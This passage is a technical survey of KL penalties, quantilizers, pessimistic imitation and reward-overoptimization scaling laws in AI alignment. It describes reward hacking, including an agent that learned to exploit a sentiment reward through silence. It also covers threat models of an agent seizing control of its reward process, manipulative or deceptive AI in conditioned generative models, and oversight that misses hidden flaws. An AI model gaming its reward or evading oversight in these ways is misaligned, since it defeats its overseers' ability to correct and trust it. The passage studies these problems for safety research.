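A system that stays close to the model may not stay close to the person, because imitation and safety depend on opposite directions of the KL divergence. Training on demonstrations reduces KL(person ‖ model), so the model learns to give reasonable probability to whatever the person does. Safety requires a small KL(system ‖ person), so that the system does little that the person wouldn't do. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) points out that a designer who has only an expert's demonstrations can estimate KL(expert ‖ policy) but not KL(policy ‖ expert).

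Suppose a person produces ordinary plans 90% of the time, good plans 10% of the time and flawed plans never. A model that imitates her, the prior in the three-plan example, produces flawed plans 0.1% of the time. KL(person ‖ model) is only 0.001 nats, but a 10% quantilizer that samples from the model draws a flawed plan 1% of the time, and its KL divergence from the person is infinite. Taylor's limit on hidden costs still holds, but only if the designer estimates the average cost k from the model's plans, because the person's own record would suggest that k is zero.

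### Bayesian imitation in new situations

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that an optimizer can exploit this gap even if the imitator's inference is perfect. Their imitator assigns weights to every program that could have chosen the person's past actions, starting with 2^−ℓ for a program of ℓ bits. It updates the weights on those actions by Bayes' rule, then predicts the next action by taking the weighted average of the programs' predictions. This is Solomonoff induction, an ideal form of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly.

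The argument has five steps.

1. Choose an event E that has never happened, such as the agent being about to email the White House. Take any program that the imitator is considering, and write a modified version that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues a high score.
2. The modification adds some number of bits, Δ, to describe the event, the score and the search for a high-scoring policy. The modified program therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
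3. As long as E has not happened, the two programs make the same predictions, so the record cannot favor either of them. The ratio of their weights stays the same however long the record is.
4. The same holds for every program, so when E first happens, the modified programs have at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it.
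5. The log ratio between that policy and the imitator is then at most Δ · ln 2 for every sequence, so the KL divergence is at most Δ · ln 2 nats.

Theorem 1 makes this precise. Let U be any score for a complete history, and let E happen for the first time after a history h. For any value v below the best expected score achievable from there, some policy has an expected score above v and a KL divergence from the imitator of less than

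(d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · P(h))) / ln 2

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the quantity in brackets. P(h) is the probability that the imitator assigned to the history, and d is a constant that covers code such as the search. The divergence counts all of the agent's remaining actions, for the observations that make it largest. The imitator's predictions of the environment determine the expected scores. The proof supports a tighter bound than the printed one, with the sum multiplied by ln 2 instead of divided by it.

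If the sum is 100 bits, the tighter bound is 69 nats for the rest of the agent's life. Spread over a million actions, that is less than 0.0001 nats per action. The v · P(h) term is the hardest to judge because P(h) may be a complicated number, although a suitable choice of v can make the product simpler.

The bound doesn't depend on how safely the person behaved or on how long the agent will act. More training data helps only by including simple events so that they are no longer new, and another simple event is always still to come. For example, reaching time step one trillion is a simple event because the number takes fewer bits to specify than most numbers of similar size. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The agent can also imitate the model with no KL divergence until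 a simple new event occurs, then use its whole KL budget on the switch.

As with other rare failures, a cap on the density ratio protects better here than a KL limit. Suppose the imitator gives the high-scoring policy a probability of 2^−100. A KL limit of 4.6 nats rules out switching to that policy with certainty, but it allows a switch with a probability of about 7%. A quantilizer that draws from the top 1% of whole lifetimes can raise the probability only to 100 × 2^−100, which is still negligible. If the imitator instead gives the policy a probability of 2^−10, the quantilizer's limit is about 10%.

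Cohen and colleagues compare KL with total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved but ignores the ratios between new and old probabilities. Under a total variation limit, only the actions the system rates as optimal become more likely, even if the prior is a perfect copy of the person. A KL limit at least prevents the system from taking actions that have zero probability under the prior.

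The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy with a small KL penalty exists. That policy is harmful only if near-maximal scores are harmful. To argue that they are, Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can permanently secure maximal reward only by taking control of the process that supplies it. They also assume that the agent is capable enough to recognize such strategies.

### The silent teacher

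Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real language model has a similar weakness, using the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which had been trained only to predict text. Their agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A separate classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and that score was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the prior for the teacher's lines.

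The first experiments used the usual fixed penalty per token, which either failed to restrain the agent once it had found a high-scoring strategy or was so strong that the agent never learned anything. Later experiments used a network built to control its own KL divergence, with a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and short turns leave room for more replies. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing added little divergence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which added divergence only once and let it fit in more replies. With 10 nats it could not guarantee silence, but it used almost the whole budget to make silence more likely.

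GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the teacher that had moved less far from the prior.

| Comparison | Preferred as better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20 nats | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10 nats | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

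Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversation without changing the total KL budget, which halved the average KL divergence per token. Silence remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A low average per token therefore provides little assurance in a long conversation, and they recommend that developers think in terms of the total.

Conditioning on an event with a probability of one in 22,000 produces a divergence of 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student's remarks with silence. They infer that the agent diverged more from the people who wrote the training text than from the model of those people. This is plausible, but they did not measure how often such conversations occur in the training data.

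The experiment was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which was discarded because the agent had learned too little. It does show that an optimizer can produce a lasting change in behavior with one early departure from the prior. It doesn't test the claim that high-scoring policies tend to be simple because they are high-scoring, since silence is simple for other reasons. In the conference version, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) still describe existing systems as too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

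### An imitator that asks for help

They propose to fix this by replacing the averaging imitator with a pessimistic one that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had developed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021).

1. Rank the possible models of the person by their current weight.
2. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models.
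3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. Use the remaining probability to ask the person what to do.

For example, suppose a driving system has two models that fit the record equally well. In a new situation, one predicts a 90% chance that the driver will brake and a 10% chance that the driver will swerve. The other predicts a 60% chance of braking and a 40% chance of accelerating. An averaging imitator would accelerate with probability 20%, which an optimizer could increase. The pessimistic imitator brakes with probability 60%, never swerves or accelerates on its own, and asks for help the other 40% of the time.

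If the true model is among those kept, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so for any policy π,

KL(π ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π ‖ person)

A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person, so anything the person would never do stays impossible. The chance that the imitator ever drops the true model is at most α divided by that model's starting weight.

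Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator, without an optimizer, on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. Each client wanted a particular random mix of four features, such as vegetarian options, and would quit after clear evidence of the wrong mix. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the agent. At step 1,000 of one run, the best-supported model gave one recommendation a probability of 22%, but the imitator used 11%, the lowest probability among the models it had kept. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator averaged about 487 requests for help per run, covering roughly 4% of recommendations, and no client quit.

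The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than this result. Under the theory, the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking for help is provably finite, so requests become rarer. But the bound on that sum grows roughly as 1/w^4, where w is the true model's starting weight. For the travel agent, the bound is about 10^50 if all the models start out equally probable.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned this dependence in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post in which Michael Cohen (2021) introduced the method. He argued that the number of requests could grow in inverse proportion to the true model's starting weight, which may be extremely small. In a simple case, N models are equally probable, and each wrong model disagrees with the person on just one decision, a different one for each model. Each answer eliminates one wrong model,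 so the imitator may need about N answers.

Cohen replied that early observations would normally eliminate wrong models much faster than this. The remaining wrong models would be those that imitate accurately until they have a good opportunity to do harm, much like the modified programs in the proof of Theorem 1. The number of requests would then depend on the ratio of those models' weight to the true model's weight. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched an algorithm for a simplified case in which requests grow roughly in proportion to that ratio. Christiano thought the ratio could still be enormous, so the two sides disagree mainly about how common such models are.

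The repair also requires someone to be available to answer, possibly forever. If the models disagree completely, the imitator gives every action a probability of zero, and no policy that always acts has a finite KL divergence from it. The optimizer must therefore be free to do nothing. The hypotheses must include the true model from the start, which is unrealistic when a human being is what is being modeled, and the designer has to estimate that model's starting weight to choose α. Nobody can run the exact method, and Cohen and colleagues describe practical approximation as an open problem.

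Commenters on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, questioned how well such a system could perform. One objected that the approach works only until a designer wants something she couldn't do herself. Another argued that rewards generalize further than behavior, since people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps toward it. A limit based on behavior excludes some of those steps. Cohen and colleagues accept that any such limit may hold back a superhuman system, and aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman" performance.

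### Overconfident reference policies

A learned prior can also fail by ruling out too much. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots that learn with a KL penalty toward a reference policy that imitates an expert. The reference policy is a neural network that predicts a normal distribution over actions in each state, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀.

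Training rewards the network for predicting the expert's actions in the states the expert visited. Nothing in the training controls σ₀ elsewhere, and Rudner and colleagues found that it tends to collapse toward zero. The network is then most confident in states for which it has no data. If the robot's policy has mean μ, the KL divergence includes the term

(μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²)

If the means differ by 0.5, this term is 12.5 when σ₀ is 0.1 and 1,250 when σ₀ is 0.01. The penalty then forces the robot to copy an essentially arbitrary prediction. The gradients also grow in proportion to 1/σ₀², which makes training unstable.

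Rudner and colleagues fixed the reference policy's average actions at a level that achieved 60% of the best performance and changed only their variance. Smaller variances produced larger penalties and gradients, and the robot's returns became unstable or stayed low. Setting a minimum variance did not solve the problem, because it keeps the penalty finite but doesn't make it weaker in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones.

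Their repair uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. The penalty is then strong near the demonstrations and weak elsewhere. A simulated robot hand learning to open a door reached a stable success rate of 90% within 100,000 interactions, a quarter of what the previous leading method needed. Another test on this task compared reference policies that had the same average actions and differed only in their uncertainty estimates. The success rate was nearly 100% with estimates from the Gaussian process and at most 20% with estimates from neural networks.

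The method takes more computing time. On a simulated running task, each round of training took 46.5 seconds instead of 12 with 15,000 data points, but only 16 seconds with 1,000. A single demonstration of 1,000 steps worked as well as 15 on that task.

The neural-network estimates that failed on the door included ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks. Cohen and colleagues mention an ensemble as a possible step toward a practical pessimistic imitator, but warn against relying on one where mistakes could be catastrophic. Rudner and colleagues' result supports that caution. Networks that agree in an unfamiliar state may all be making the same error, in which case a pessimistic imitator would not ask for help.

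The Gaussian process and the pessimistic imitator handle missing data in opposite ways. The Gaussian process relaxes the penalty, so the score determines what the robot does. This worked because the score measured task success and simulated mistakes were harmless. If the score is wrong, the same freedom lets the system exploit its errors. The pessimistic imitator leaves the decision to a person, which is safer but slower.

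### Language models as the trusted distribution

Nobody can write down a distribution over sensible human plans, so a language model trained on human writing is the obvious substitute. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* examines this idea. A designer prompts the model to write as a good person describing how to accomplish a task, draws several answers and keeps the best.

Jermyn argues that this adds little to the model itself. A single answer is about as safe and capable as the person it imitates. Asking for an exceptionally capable author, or choosing the best of many answers, increases capability but also selects for unusual authors and situations. The model may write as a biologist more capable than any living one, or as a deceptive AI pretending to be a good biologist. Choosing the best of 100 answers also takes 100 times the computation and provides at most 6.6 bits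 of optimization. Jermyn suspects that a larger model would be a better use of that computation.

One reply to the post is that quantilizers are meant to be safer than a system that searches for the highest score without a generative model, not to make generative models themselves safer. This assumes that the training distribution is safe and the task needs only mild selection. On this view, the safety of the training distribution matters more than the usual trade-off between selection and safety. That fits the guarantee, which limits how much more common a deceptive author can become but does not limit how common such authors were to begin with.

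Another reply suggests asking the model for work only somewhat better than usual, training it on the results, and repeating. Each request stays plausible while the standard rises. Jermyn finds this better than asking directly for superhuman work, but doubts that it is safe, because a series of small steps could still lead from an average person to a dangerous system. Each round of training also changes the prior, so limiting each step doesn't limit the total distance from human writing.

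In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues advise designers to condition on likely rather than unlikely circumstances. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a post by a researcher Hubinger mentored, supports this advice with a calculation. Suppose a designer asks a model for a research paper from a world in which some fortunate event has happened. The event has probability x in an ordinary world. In a world that a manipulative AI secretly controls, the AI may arrange the event to gain influence over whoever reads the paper. If it always does so, conditioning on the event multiplies the odds of a manipulated world by 1/x.

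If the odds of a manipulated world start at 1 to 1,000, assuming an event with a probability of 1% raises them to 1 to 10, and assuming one with a probability of 0.01% raises them to 10 to 1. Error selection occurs here as it did with the flawed plans, because a manipulated world makes any assumed success more likely than an ordinary world does.

The post derives a minimum acceptable probability for a condition, equal to the starting odds of manipulation times the odds that the designer's best alternative succeeds. If those odds are 1 to 1,000 and 1 to 4, the minimum is 1 in 4,000. At that point the odds of manipulation are 4 to 1, so the designer would succeed only 20% of the time even if every ordinary world supplied a perfect answer, which is no better than the alternative.

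These figures assume that the AI can anticipate every condition and always meets it. If it arranged the event only one time in 100, the odds would rise a hundredth as much. The starting odds are also unknown and depend on what the model has learned about AI. Removing text that makes a manipulative AI seem likely would lower them, but probably also make the model less capable.

Splitting a request can also reduce the risk. Say a project needs two independent breakthroughs, each with a probability of 1%. If the odds of a non-ordinary world start at 1 to 1,000, conditioning on both breakthroughs at once raises them to 10 to 1, so the result comes from an ordinary world 9% of the time. Asking for each breakthrough in a separate imagined world raises the odds to 1 to 10 in each, so both results come from ordinary worlds 83% of the time.

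## Choosing the strength of the conditioning

Every remedy requires the designer to choose a number: the power ζ, the tilt strength λ, the threshold b, the fraction q or the number of draws n. In the three-plan example, the best tilt strength is about 12, but finding it required knowing the true value of every plan. With a real system, a designer can usually assess the true values of only a few options, and may get some of those wrong.

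### Measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as optimization gets stronger. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to pick the better answer in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those choices, then optimized a language model against each of the smaller models. The smaller model's output is the score, and the gold model's output represents true value.

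As the language model moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

R is the gain in gold score. The coefficient α controls the early gain, and β controls how much errors reduce R. Both coefficients depend on the reward model and change smoothly with its size.

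According to these formulas, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at 2 nats (the best of about 19 answers), the best of about 8,100 answers would be no better than a single draw. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large as at the peak.

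Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. There is more reason to doubt the reinforcement learning formula, because its slope is infinite at the origin. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a reward model, with GPT-4 judging quality. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted those results about equally well.

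A KL divergence that is safe for one method may be too large or needlessly small for another. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gain or the same decline. KL divergence was more dependable within one method. For example, language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

In these experiments, the KL penalty let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but not a higher gold score. It affected the gold score only as early stopping would, by ending progress along the same curve sooner. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and that their algorithm, PPO, already limits how fast the model changes. If the result holds, choosing λ amounts to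 choosing when to stop training.

### How much data a KL budget needs

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but found no simple formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If people have compared M pairs of answers and the KL budget is K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and ln M.

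In the model, the true reward of each possible answer is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random share p of the answers is relevant. Two limits then apply.

1. Under the original model, rewards are normal, so by the Donsker–Varadhan inequality a budget of K nats allows an average gain of at most σ · √(2K).
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons say nothing about any other answer, so no system can gain more on average than it would by always picking the best of those 2pM. That gain is at most σ · √(2 · ln(1 + 2pM)).

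The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. It can grow by about 2.3 nats with ten times as many comparisons, but doubling the achievable gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power.

The theorem gives a growth rate but not a number that a designer can use. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the upper limit stops rising at 13.3 nats, but the strategy that Aouad and colleagues construct stops improving at about half that. A designer also doesn't know p. The theorem explains why the curve flattens but not why it falls, because the score in their construction is the average true reward given the comparisons. Optimizing that score too hard increases KL without benefit but never lowers the expected true reward.

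In their experiments, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from up to 300,000 comparisons supplied by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The experiments measured the peak gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts. For the smallest model, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, against 80.3% for the square root of M. Plain ln M explained almost as much, 99.0%, but the square root of ln M fit better for the larger models. The fit concerns the peak score rather than the KL divergence at which it occurred, so it supports the budget rule only indirectly.

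### Weak penalties in reasoning-model training

*SAGE* describes how some developers weaken or drop the KL penalty when they train models on problems with checkable answers. They do this to widen the range of problems solved, but it somewhat reduces stability.

With a checker that gives a reward of 1 or 0, the common KL coefficient of 0.001 barely limits how far the model moves from the prior. If the original model solves a problem 10% of the time, always solving it requires a KL divergence of 2.3 nats, which adds a penalty of only 0.0023. The penalty still preserves the prior's odds among the answers that pass. If another 0.1% of the original model's answers are wrong but pass the checker, such answers make up about 1% of the total at the optimum under a weak penalty. With no penalty, every mixture of passing answers earns the same reward, so the objective doesn't limit the share of wrong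 ones.

The danger is greater on hard problems. If the original model solves a problem only 0.1% of the time and gives a wrong answer that passes the checker just as often, half of its passing answers are wrong, and that proportion stays the same even at an exact optimum.

A developer can also reset the penalty by making the current model the new reference. The tilts then add up, as they do in an uncorrected design search, so two rounds of training at λ are equivalent to one at 2λ. In the three-plan example, training at λ = 6 gives a mean true value of 0.61. Resetting once and training again at λ = 6 raises the mean to 0.68, but after three resets, each followed by the same training, the total tilt is 24 and the mean falls to 0.36.

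### The hacking threshold

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study methods that draw several answers and select among them by score. They define the hacking threshold as the setting beyond which true reward falls while the score and the KL divergence keep rising.

They claim that, for best-of-n and similar methods, average true reward can change direction at most once as the setting increases. This allows four shapes: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, or steady decline. The shape is supposed to depend only on whether true reward is rising or falling at the very bottom and the very top of the ranking by score.

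This claim is too broad. Let u be an answer's rank by score, from 0 to 1, and suppose its true reward is u − 2u² + 1.15u³. True reward then rises up to a rank of 0.36, falls until 0.79 and rises again. Because it rises at both ends, the theorem implies steady improvement. But the average true reward under best-of-n is 0.121 for one draw, 0.127 for two and 0.124 for five, after which it climbs toward 0.15. The error in the proof is that a result about a fixed function is applied to one that changes with the setting. For best-of-n, the average is certain to turn at most once if true reward itself turns at most once along the ranking. Otherwise, a designer who stops at the first decline may miss a better setting.

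In the three-plan example, mean true value rises to a single peak and then falls as the conditioning gets stronger, because good plans outrank ordinary ones and flawed plans outrank both. The table gives the mean true value for each method at its best setting, and at half and twice that strength.

| Method | Half as strong | Best setting | Twice as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | 0.61 (λ = 6) | 0.68 (λ = 12) | 0.36 (λ = 24) |
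| Best-of-n | 0.74 (n = 18) | 0.77 (n = 35) | 0.75 (n = 70) |
| Quantilizer | 0.65 (q = 20%) | 0.79 (q = 10%) | 0.78 (q = 5%) |

Overshooting does more harm with the tilt than with best-of-n or quantilizers. The odds of a flawed plan grow exponentially with λ under the tilt, but only about in proportion to n or 1/q under the other two, so an error by a factor of two matters much less there. The hard threshold is the most sensitive to small errors, as the jump from 0.80 to 0.81 showed. When true values are uncertain, this is a reason to prefer a method that is less sensitive to its setting, even before comparing how well each method does at its best setting.

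### Soft best-of-n, best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Soft best-of-n draws n answers from the prior and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λr). At λ = 0 this is a single draw from the prior, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. For a fixed λ, it approaches the tilted distribution as n increases. Like best-of-n, it caps the density ratio to the prior at n, but the designer has to choose both n and λ.

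Khalaf and colleagues propose best-of-Poisson, which needs only one. The program draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many draws. The selected answer has a rank below u if the compulsory draw and all the extra draws do, which has probability u · exp(−μ(1 − u)). Differentiating gives its density relative to the prior:

(μu + 1) · exp(μ(u − 1))

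Best-of-Poisson is very close to tilting the prior by the rank u instead of the score. At the same average rank, its KL divergence from the prior is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the exact tilt, which nobody can sample directly from a language model.

Ranks never exceed 1, so tilting by rank instead of raw score removes the effect of a heavy tail in the score. At λ = 12, tilting by rank makes no plan more than about 12 times as likely, while tilting by the raw score made flawed plans 81 times as common. The corresponding limit for best-of-Poisson is μ + 1.

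HedgeTune, also from Khalaf and colleagues, estimates the hacking threshold from a sample of answers for which the designer has both the score and the true reward.

1. Replace each score with its rank u among the sampled answers.
2. For a trial setting, calculate how quickly each answer's log probability changes as the setting increases. For best-of-n this rate is 1/n + ln u. At n = 10, a further increase in n therefore favors answers ranked above about 0.90 and disfavors the rest.
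3. Multiply each answer's rate by its true reward, and average the products under the distribution that the trial setting produces. The result is the slope of average true reward.
4. Search for the setting at which the slope is zero, and round it to a whole number for best-of-n.

For soft best-of-n, the slope is zero when true reward and rank have zero covariance among the selected answers. The same condition determined the best tilt in the three-plan example.

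Khalaf and colleagues first tested the method on 60,000 answers to one prompt, using a score that agreed with true reward except at the top, where they reversed the relationship. Even when they reversed it for only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ earned about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n at about 50 or more draws.

They then trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences from a larger one. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. Where overoptimization occurred, HedgeTune found the peak in true reward. Where true reward only fell as the score rose, the best λ was zero, which means sampling from the prior. The larger model supplied the true rewards by scoring 12,600 answers to every prompt, far more than most designers will have. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting true rewards from a language model acting as judge or from a reward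 model too expensive for routine use.

### Tempering the prior

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, add a second setting by raising the prior to a power as well. In the notation used here, their distribution is

π(x) ∝ p(x)^α · exp(λr(x))

With α = 1 this is the ordinary tilted distribution. A larger α favors plans that are already likely, α = 0 removes the effect of the prior's probabilities, and a negative α favors unlikely plans. Adding (α − 1) · ln p(x) to the weighted score in the KL-regularized objective gives the same formula. When α > 1, this term rewards the system for choosing typical plans.

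Changing λ cannot reproduce the effect of changing α. For positive α, the formula equals [p(x) · exp((λ/α) · r(x))]^α. The ratio λ/α sets the balance between prior and score, and the outer exponent α then sharpens or flattens the resulting distribution, as cooling does to a posterior.

Suppose each kind of plan in the three-plan example is a single plan. With α = 2 and λ = 26, good plans make up 95% of the total, flawed plans make up 1.7%, and the mean true value is 0.78, compared with at most 0.68 when α = 1. Squaring the prior turned the 100-to-1 odds in favor of good plans into 10,000 to 1, which allowed a stronger tilt.

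However, this depends on how probability divides among individual plans. If there are a million ordinary plans, 100,000 good ones and one flawed one, the flawed plan is by far the most probable individual plan. Setting α = 2 raises its share from 0.1% to 52% before the score has any effect. A language model with many ways to write a good answer and one stock phrase could show the same problem. An ordinary tilt avoids this problem because it depends only on the total probability at each score.

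Wang and colleagues extend the formula to several models, multiplying each model's log probability or reward by its own weight.

1. Take a set of calibration questions with known answers, and draw candidate answers from the original model.
2. Record each candidate's true reward and its score from every model.
3. Start with every weight at 1, and calculate each candidate's chance of selection.
4. Calculate the average true reward under those chances, with an optional penalty on large weights.
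5. Adjust the weights to raise that average, and repeat for 500 steps.

The penalty in step 4 prevents the weights from growing forever when the best policy is to pick one answer with certainty.

Their first experiment used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with pictures. The prior was LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text, and an artificial score favored the correct answer at a rate the researchers could vary. They fitted α and λ on 200 questions and tested them on 4,041 others. LLaVA alone was right 63.4% of the time when it sampled its answers and 66.1% when it gave its most probable answer. The fitted combination was generally more accurate than either LLaVA or the score alone.

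The fitted settings depended on the score's accuracy. α was near zero for an accurate score, so the prior had little effect, and larger for a mediocre one. When the score was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate for guessing, λ became negative, so a high score counted against an answer. A version with α fixed at 1 and no negative λ, which Wang and colleagues describe as essentially HedgeTune, set λ to zero in these cases and used only the prior.

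The second experiment combined four small language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One model generated up to 200 candidate answers, and each of the four scored them by the probability it assigned to the text. The table gives accuracy on 1,119 test problems, averaged over different numbers of candidates.

| Model writing the answers | One sample | Best-of-n, best single rating | Fitted weights, sampling | Fitted weights, top candidate |
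|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

Best-of-n also achieves most of the improvement over a single sample. The fitted weights add at most 3.4 percentage points, and they added nothing when the strongest model wrote the answers. When Gemma wrote them, its own weight was close to zero and the weight of Phi, the strongest model, was 34, so the gain came largely from a better model choosing among a weaker one's answers. The experiment involved no learned reward model for the system to exploit, so it is better evidence about combining models than about preventing reward hacking.

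### Statistical rules for ζ

Statisticians have developed several ways to choose the power of a likelihood, and each pursues a different goal.

- SafeBayes, the method behind Grünwald and van Ommen's power of 0.4, goes through the data in order. It measures how badly parameter values drawn from the current power posterior predict the next observation, and it picks the ζ between 0 and 1 with the lowest total loss.
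- Bayesian cross-validation leaves out one observation at a time and picks the ζ whose averaged prediction for it is best.
- Holmes and Walker's information matching picks the ζ at which an observation is expected to change the prior by as much as it would if the model were correct. If real data scatter more than the model allows, ζ comes out below 1.
- Coarsening sets ζ from the amount of corruption the statistician expects, so it relies on knowledge from outside the data.

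SafeBayes and Bayesian cross-validation can give very different results despite their similar descriptions. Suppose two parameter values are equally probable, and one gives the next observation a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. Cross-validation averages the two probabilities to get 0.5, then takes the logarithmic loss, which is 0.69. SafeBayes averages the two logarithmic losses, which gives 1.20. Cross-validation can therefore reward a spread of wrong parameter values whose average predicts well, which SafeBayes would penalize.

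*Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) shows that different methods can choose very different powers. In a simulated regression where the model left out a relevant variable, SafeBayes settled on a roughly constant power as the sample grew to 5,000 observations, while the power from Bayesian cross-validation shrank almost in proportion to 1/n. The power probably shrank because the model assumed a noise variance of 1 but the missing variable had raised it to 2, and a very wide posterior added the missing variance to the predictions. On wage data from a 1988 US census survey, SafeBayes usually chose a power close to 1, while Bayesian cross-validation chose an effectively infinite one, which means ignoring the prior and using the best-fitting parameters.

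Ray and colleagues also prove that, in large samples, the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the best-fitting parameters if a power chosen from the data shrinks more slowly than 1/n. If the power shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, the posterior mean is also as good as the best-fitting estimate, because the prior shifts it only slightly compared with random error.

For 10,000 observations, these rates correspond to powers of about 0.0001 and 0.01. In the earlier measurement example, with a standard normal prior and unit noise, 10,000 measurements that average 1.0 count as 10 observations at ζ = 0.001, so the posterior mean is 0.91. The average has a standard error of 0.01, so the prior has moved the estimate by about nine standard errors. Coarsening deliberately lets the power shrink like 1/n, so the normal approximation doesn't apply to it.

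These guarantees ensure that the posterior settles on the best-fitting parameters, but those parameters may still be wrong about rare cases, to which the rules based on predictive fit give little weight. In the three-plan example, the score is wrong by 1.0 on 0.1% of plans, which adds 0.001 to its mean squared error. A score that instead rated every ordinary plan 0.05 too high would have a mean squared error of 0.0022. The second score fits worse on average, yet conditioning on its highest values would select good plans. Planning also lacks the real observations that rules based on predictive fit need.

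### Failures the overseer cannot see

Every method that locates a peak needs true values, which someone has to supply. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that existing remedies for reward hacking fail when the human overseer cannot detect the problem. The same argument applies to choosing the strength of the conditioning. If an overseer misses the flaws in some plans and records their true value as 1.0, her ratings agree with the score everywhere. HedgeTune then finds no peak, and the strongest available setting looks best.

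A small trusted sample works well against errors that are common and easy to recognize. In the ScienceQA experiment, 200 questions were enough because the artificial score was often wrong and the correct answers were known. But in the three-plan example, 200 plans drawn from the prior would include no flawed plan 82% of the time, and the designer would again see no reason to stop.

The overseer can do much better by choosing which plans to check. Scores are easy to compute, so she can draw 10,000 plans, rank them by score and examine only the top 100, about 10 of which will be flawed. This finds rare errors with few checks, provided that she recognizes an error when she sees one and that stronger optimization doesn't reach errors that don't appear in the sample.

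A designer can choose q for a quantilizer without judging any optimized plan, as long as she knows how much harm ordinary behavior causes. If the average hidden harm under the prior is k and she will accept an average of c, she can set q = k/c. With k = 0.001 and c = 0.01, q is 10%. She may be able to estimate k from records of past accidents or losses, even if nobody could have predicted them from the plans. The rule still fails if ordinary behavior does harm that nobody has noticed.

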